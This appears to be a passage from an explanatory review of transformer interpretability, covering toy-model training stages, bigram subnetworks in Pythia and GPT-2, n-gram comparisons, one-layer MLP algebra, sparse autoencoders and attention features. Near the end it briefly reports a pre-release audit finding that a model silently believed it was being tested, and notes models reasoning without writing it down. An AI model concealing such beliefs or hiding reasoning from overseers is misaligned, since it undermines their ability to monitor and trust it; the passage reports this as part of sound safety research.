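The models' first plateau was close to this value. At that stage they used only the last two tokens, and only their first few layers affected the prediction.

To lower its loss from 1.21 to 0.69, a model only has to learn when to apply its existing rule for completing groups of three. If the tokens just before the last group also form a valid group of three, the last token almost certainly completes another. Parley trained simple classifiers to read the hidden symbols from the residual stream, and found that the symbol for this neighbouring group became readable when the loss dropped. At later stages the models also represented hidden symbols that cover larger parts of the sentence. In the models with 6 and 12 layers, the most abstract information was in place by the middle layer, and the later layers used it to refine the prediction.

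These results agree with the bigram studies that local patterns come first. They differ on what comes next, because here the model moves beyond short patterns by working out the sentence's hidden structure, which can change which short pattern applies. An account based only on longer and longer n-grams would leave out that step. At the first plateau the model already uses two tokens, so this isn't a zero-layer stage. Parley's training gave his models no separate incentive to learn the other next-token predictions that an ordinary language model makes, so the sizes and lengths of his stages may not carry over to natural text.

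Parley uses "local" and "abstract" differently from Wang and colleagues. Parley's early patterns are local because they involve nearby tokens, and the later symbols are abstract because they summarize long stretches of text. For Wang and colleagues, a pattern is local if it holds for a small group of words and abstract if it holds for a large group. A rule such as "a noun often follows 'the'" is local in the first sense and abstract in the second, and both studies suggest that a model would learn it early.

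### Simple patterns or frequent ones?

Such a rule is also very common, which suggests another explanation for the order. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, points out that models may favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones. Simple patterns would still come first, because they are also the frequent ones in most data.

The formulas of Im and colleagues are consistent with both explanations. The output matrix starts to grow before the other two, which favours bigrams over patterns that need attention. But the logit for each bigram grows in proportion to P(b) P(c | b), the share of the text that the bigram makes up, so the logit for a pair 1,000 times as common as another starts growing about 1,000 times as fast. A model may therefore learn a common skip-trigram before a rare bigram such as "Barack Obama". The averages in the studies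 above can't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to compare short and long patterns that occur equally often in the training text.

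## What carries over to full-size language models

People study zero-layer and one-layer models mainly to learn about much larger ones, and some of the results carry over. Large models form induction heads from the same parts as two-layer models, and some of a large model's parameters can predict the next token from the current one alone. But a zero-layer model makes this prediction with its direct path, whereas larger models rely more on their first MLP layer, which attention-only models don't have.

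### Why start small?

The equations for a one-layer attention-only model are exact and complete, so a researcher can check any claim about the model against them. Some of the algebra also applies to larger models, because their attention heads still read from the residual stream and add to it. Elhage and colleagues found circuits in large models that involve only heads and embeddings.

Testing a hypothesis on a small model also takes little compute. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly tested whether a model can fit more attention behaviours than it has heads. They generated data with five artificial heads and trained a model to imitate them with two heads, each a weighted mix of the five. The weights formed a regular geometric pattern, like the one seen for neurons in earlier toy models. The pattern tended to appear only if the OV circuits were sparse. The team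 later used the same kind of mixing to study attention in an 18-layer model.

The exact equations become too long to read as layers are added, even without MLPs. In an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, a route from a token to the logits can pass through any of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer, so each layer multiplies the number of routes by 13. Two layers give 169 routes, and 12 give about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues could ignore the routes through two heads in their two-layer model because these hardly affected the loss, but they suspected that such routes matter more in larger models.

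MLPs are a bigger obstacle, because they hold two thirds of a standard layer's parameters (8d² out of 12d², where d is the width). Attention heads hold the other third, but Elhage and colleagues think researchers can't fully understand even that third without understanding the MLPs, because many heads interact with them.

The residual stream also gets more crowded as models get deeper. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have written to it. A head in layer 26 reads the combined output of the earlier layers along with the token embeddings, while a head in a one-layer model reads only the embeddings.

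Instead of using small models, researchers can study a large model on one narrow task, such as completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Some researchers would rather train a toy model on the task. In a large model, the heads that pick the name also do other things on other text, which a study of the narrow task can miss. An explanation of a toy model trained only on the task can cover everything the model does. It may not apply to the large model, but at least that limitation is obvious.

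Some researchers who study narrow tasks mostly agree. Sentences of exactly this form are rare in web text, so a language model has little reason to be good at them, and a toy model might teach us as much as a large one. But a toy model can't explain why a particular large model behaved strangely in a particular situation. Researchers have to look at the large model to explain that, and probably at how it behaves on other text too.

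They also point out that the standard account of induction heads has the same weakness. It describes what the heads do on repeated text, but they also do other things. The reply is that repeated text is much more common than sentences about John and Mary, and that induction seems to be the heads' main job on ordinary text too. If so, the account is useful though incomplete. The evidence about ordinary text is informal, since it comes from looking at the heads on many random examples.

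### Bigram predictions in larger models

The most detailed evidence on bigrams in larger models comes from *Bigram Subnetworks*. Chang and Bergen froze the weights of trained Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters. They then searched for a small set of parameters that would make bigram predictions when all the others were set to zero.

The search gives each parameter a number m and multiplies the parameter by σ(m/T), which is between 0 and 1. T shrinks during the search, which pushes each multiplier towards 0 or 1, so the model ends up either keeping a parameter or dropping it. The search adjusts only the m's, to minimize

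(cross-entropy with the bigram probabilities) + λ × (average multiplier)

A larger λ leads to a smaller subnetwork. The search excludes the embedding, unembedding and layer normalization, so every subnetwork keeps all three.

Chang and Bergen tested each subnetwork by correlating its loss on each token with that of a true bigram model. The correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for the best subnetwork of each of the eight models, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. It levelled off once the subnetwork had about 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the full model. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 1.4 million parameters reached a correlation of 0.959. That is 0.17% of the parameters covered by the search, though the subnetwork also uses roughly 200 million parameters in the embedding and unembedding.

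More of the subnetwork's parameters are in the first MLP layer than in any other layer. This raises the question of how much the direct path does, and Chang and Bergen tested it by removing everything between the embedding and the unembedding. They also tried putting a single fitted matrix in the gap. These are the correlations with bigram losses:

| Model | Full model | Best subnetwork | Embedding and unembedding only | With a fitted matrix between them |
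|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.987 | 0.680 | 0.921 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. In Pythia 1B, the embedding and unembedding alone explain 39% of the variance, while the best subnetwork explains 97%. In Pythia 160M, the embedding and unembedding explain only 9%. So W_U W_E has some bigram information in these models, but it is a poor guide to the bigram predictions they can make. This fits the description of the direct path as a residual that fills in what the layers leave out.

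The last column suggests what is missing. With a matrix L in the gap, the logits are

logits = W_U L W_E t

A zero-layer model doesn't need L, because training can build it into W_E. In a deeper model, the layers also use the embeddings for other purposes, so it may be better to convert them into next-token predictions later. In two of the three models, a single linear map does most of this conversion, though the models themselves may not do it linearly.

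### The first layer and the rest of training

The conversion seems to happen largely in the first layer. For each layer, Chang and Bergen fitted one linear map from the residual stream back to the token embeddings and another forward to the final vectors, just before the unembedding. They then measured how far each map rotates a typical direction, using the angles of its complex eigenvalues. A small angle means that the two sets of vectors are already closely aligned. These are the median angles:

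| Model | Map to | Before the first layer | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, full model | Token embeddings | 0.0° | 56.2° |
| GPT-2 large, full model | Final vectors | 70.5° | 46.3° |
| Pythia 160M, bigram subnetwork | Token embeddings | 0.0° | 47.0° |
| Pythia 160M, bigram subnetwork | Final vectors | 68.5° | 34.5° |

After one layer, the vectors are closer to the final predictions than to the tokens they started from. Random subnetworks with the same number of parameters in each part of the model produced a much smaller change.

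A good bigram subnetwork doesn't prove that the full model uses it, because a search over hundreds of millions of parameters can find useful combinations by chance. Even in an untrained Pythia 1B, the search found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.896. With trained embeddings and random weights everywhere else, the correlation reached 0.986, almost the same as in the trained model. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in the embeddings, in a form that the layers have to convert.

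The stronger evidence comes from removing the subnetworks. Removing the bigram subnetwork severely damaged the full model, which then just repeated one common token. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect on the model's loss.

Chang and Bergen also searched for subnetworks that best imitate the full model, instead of a bigram model. When they allowed very few parameters, these subnetworks' predictions were closer to the bigram model's than to the full model's. In Pythia 1B, the full-model subnetwork they examined had 0.93% of the parameters and contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. Removing the bigram subnetwork hurt the models about as much as or more than removing a full-model subnetwork, although the bigram subnetwork was smaller.

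So the full model needs these parameters, but it may need them for more than bigrams. If the first MLP layer puts every token into a form that later layers can use, removing part of it would damage all kinds of predictions. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction early and then revises it, and they acknowledge that other sets of parameters could produce the same predictions.

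Training checkpoints show that the subnetworks last much longer than the bigram stage. In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model was closest to them. The model was apparently still getting better at computing bigram predictions after its output had begun to depend on more context.

Later in training, it took more parameters to extract the same bigram information. With 500,000 parameters, the estimated correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at step 143,000. The first MLP layer always had the most subnetwork parameters, but the rest gradually spread out during training, and by the end 17.9% were in attention layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may partly reuse its bigram parameters for more complicated predictions.

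### How far n-gram rules describe predictions

Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with n-gram statistics without looking inside the model. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, counted n-grams in the training data and turned the counts into rules for predicting the next token. He split the texts as they had been split in training, so that no n-gram crossed a break. The rules' top prediction matched the transformer's in 68% to 79% of cases, depending on the text.

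That is a lot of agreement for such simple rules, but we can't infer much from it about how the transformer makes its predictions. A bigram table predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and so does a model that uses the rest of the article to identify the politician. Matching the top token also ignores differences in probability. If a rule gives "mind" a probability of 0.4 and the model gives it 0.95, the two can still agree on the top token, although their losses differ by about 0.86 when "mind" is the actual next token.

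A trigram rule and a skip-trigram rule may predict different tokens in the same context, so a researcher also needs a way to choose between them. Picking the rule that best matches the model's answer shows that some simple rule fits, but not how the model produced that answer.

A transformer is also unlikely to store all the counts. The number of distinct n-grams up to length N can reach N times the number of tokens in the training data. For a billion tokens and N = 7, that is up to seven billion entries, far more than a small language model has parameters. The model would have to compress the table or compute many of its entries from more general patterns.

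In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) point out that transformers can represent any n-gram model but don't necessarily rely on n-gram statistics in practice. When they trained transformers on n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities, the transformers did worse than methods based on counting. This makes sense if transformers benefit from patterns that many contexts share, since arbitrary probabilities have no such patterns.

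### One-layer models with an MLP

Adding an MLP to a one-layer model changes surprisingly little of the algebra up to the neurons. Call the MLP's two matrices W_in and W_out, and leave out biases and layer normalization. As Elhage and colleagues show, the inputs to the neurons at position i are

n_i = W_in W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_{j≤i} A^h_ij (W_in W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

This is the attention-only formula for the logits with W_in in place of W_U. One table therefore shows how much each current token excites each neuron, and each head has another table that shows the same for each attended token. With 3,072 neurons and 50,000 tokens, each table has about 154 million entries.

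The step after that is different. The MLP applies a non-linear function f to each neuron's input, and the logits become

logits_i = (attention-only logits) + W_U W_out f(n_i)

The matrix W_U W_out shows how much each neuron changes each logit, so a researcher can still read what goes into a neuron and what comes out. But even with frozen attention patterns, the logits are no longer a linear function of the tokens, so the effect of an earlier token can depend on the current one.

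As with the bilinear MLP described earlier, this lets the model raise "mind" after "keep … in" but not after "keep … at". Suppose that f replaces negative numbers with zero, and that a neuron gets 1 from the current token "in", 1 from "keep" if a head gives it full attention, and a bias of −1. Using the attention weights from the earlier examples:

| Text | From the current token | From "keep" | Bias | Total | Output |
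|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep it in | 1 | 0.965 | −1 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| keep it at | 0 | 0.909 | −1 | −0.091 | 0 |
| she lives in | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the neuron adds 3 to the logit of "mind" for each unit of output, it adds about 2.9 after "keep it in" and nothing in the other two cases.

Real neurons are rarely this tidy, because many respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) tackled this problem in a one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the neurons' outputs, a, as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

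a ≈ Σ_k f_k d_k

Each direction d_k is a feature, and f_k is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. The paper extracted many features that people could interpret.

A one-layer model suits this method because the effect of a feature on the logits is just f_k W_U W_out d_k. Researchers can look at the text that activates a feature and check whether the feature promotes sensible next tokens. In a deeper model, this calculation gives the full effect only for features in the last MLP layer, because later layers can change the effects of earlier features.

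Anthropic says its researchers tried networks that recognize handwritten digits before they tried language models, because they expected the digit networks to be easier. These networks had only 16 to 64 neurons per layer. The researchers found features for different ways of drawing each digit, but couldn't tell whether these were real parts of the computation or just clusters of similar images. Accurate reconstruction required either a huge number of features or many active features per image. The researchers wondered whether small models might be "pathological" and lack clear abstractions. If so, making a model smaller won't always make it easier to understand.

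The method carried over to bigger language models. In an eight-layer transformer, the features in the last layer looked much like those in a one-layer model, often responding to a single token and predicting plausible next ones. Earlier layers had features for more abstract things, such as causes of death or text with strong negative emotions. In models with billions of parameters, Anthropic found features that respond to the same concept in many languages. These were early observations, not a systematic count, but they suggest that a one-layer model is a better guide to the last layers of a large model than to the middle ones.

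### How one-layer models combine neurons and tokens

One-layer models with MLPs also have problems of their own, two of which Chen and Olah describe in Anthropic's updates. They had trained a one-layer model to keep most neurons inactive, hoping that each neuron would have a single meaning. But one neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to "many of" or "some of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, yet the model still made sensible predictions for each. It could do this because the current token remains in the residual stream alongside the neuron's output, which someone studying only the neurons would miss.

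Chen and Olah then removed the residual stream's contribution, so that the logits depended only on the MLP's output. Now one neuron responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" in "diplomacy". Its meaning depended on the strength of its response, since the model predicted words like "was" and "had" after a weak response and "acy" after a strong one.

A softmax makes this possible. Suppose that a neuron's output x is 1, 2 or 3, and that three tokens have logits of x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8:

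| Neuron's output | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

A different token has the highest logit each time, and multiplying all the logits by 100 would make each prediction almost certain. So one neuron can stand for three unrelated things, even if no other neuron is active. This is harder to analyze than features that each have their own direction, because doubling a neuron's output can change the prediction instead of only strengthening it.

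### Attention in larger models

Attention in larger models raises problems that can't appear in one-layer models. In their 2025 update, Jermyn and colleagues first tried to replace one attention layer of a larger model with a much wider layer of many simple heads. If the original layer contained independent skip-trigrams, the training penalty would favour giving each one its own head, with rank-one QK and OV circuits. They found heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to do induction. But the results were messy, and they suspected the training was the main problem.

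Their next method, which mixes the attention patterns of existing heads, found behaviour that would be hard to write as a list of tokens. One feature attends to whatever is surprising, such as the 2s in a list that is mostly 1s, or the first place where the pattern breaks in repetitive code. What counts as surprising depends on the rest of the text, so no fixed source token could describe the feature.

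Some of this behaviour also seems to extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 in an 18-layer model, separately and jointly. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features to reach the same error, which suggests that the two layers share much of what they represent. Analyzing each layer as if it were a one-layer model would count the shared part twice.

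They also found some evidence that where a head attends and what it moves are best studied together. In one comparison, features learned without regard to attention and then moved by the heads were much harder to interpret than features learned together with their attention patterns. The QK and OV circuits are still mathematically separate, but the useful units may be particular combinations of the two.

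To explain why a head attends where it does, they proposed learning matched pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key. Each pair gives a score, and the scores add up before the softmax. This is a bit like replacing the one-layer QK table, which has a row and a column for every token, with a shorter list of feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" analysis later produced such a list for a single prompt.

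### Is a complete explanation still the aim?

One-layer attention-only models best show what a complete explanation would look like, since the equations account for every parameter. Anthropic's interpretability team long had a similar aim for large models. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

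There were other reasons besides difficulty. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. The team also has to investigate real incidents, and often needs to find out what a model was "thinking" when it did something wrong. An investigator can make progress on that without explaining the whole model.

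Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Natural language autoencoders are a newer and very different kind of tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

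A description like this can be useful even without an equation for how the model computed the vector or will use it. It can also be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the text to be true. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Some researchers remain as ambitious as before. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that early models had misled researchers. One of these was InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. He reports that with later improvements in architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. On this view, studying neurons directly may work better than first rewriting them as features.

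The Hindustan Times reported his results for GPT-2 XL in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that this will lead to a complete understanding, because a neuron with a clear main meaning can still have an unexpected effect in combination with others. The one-layer example of "it's", "and/" and "many of" shows how much can depend on such combinations, even with a single MLP and the current token.
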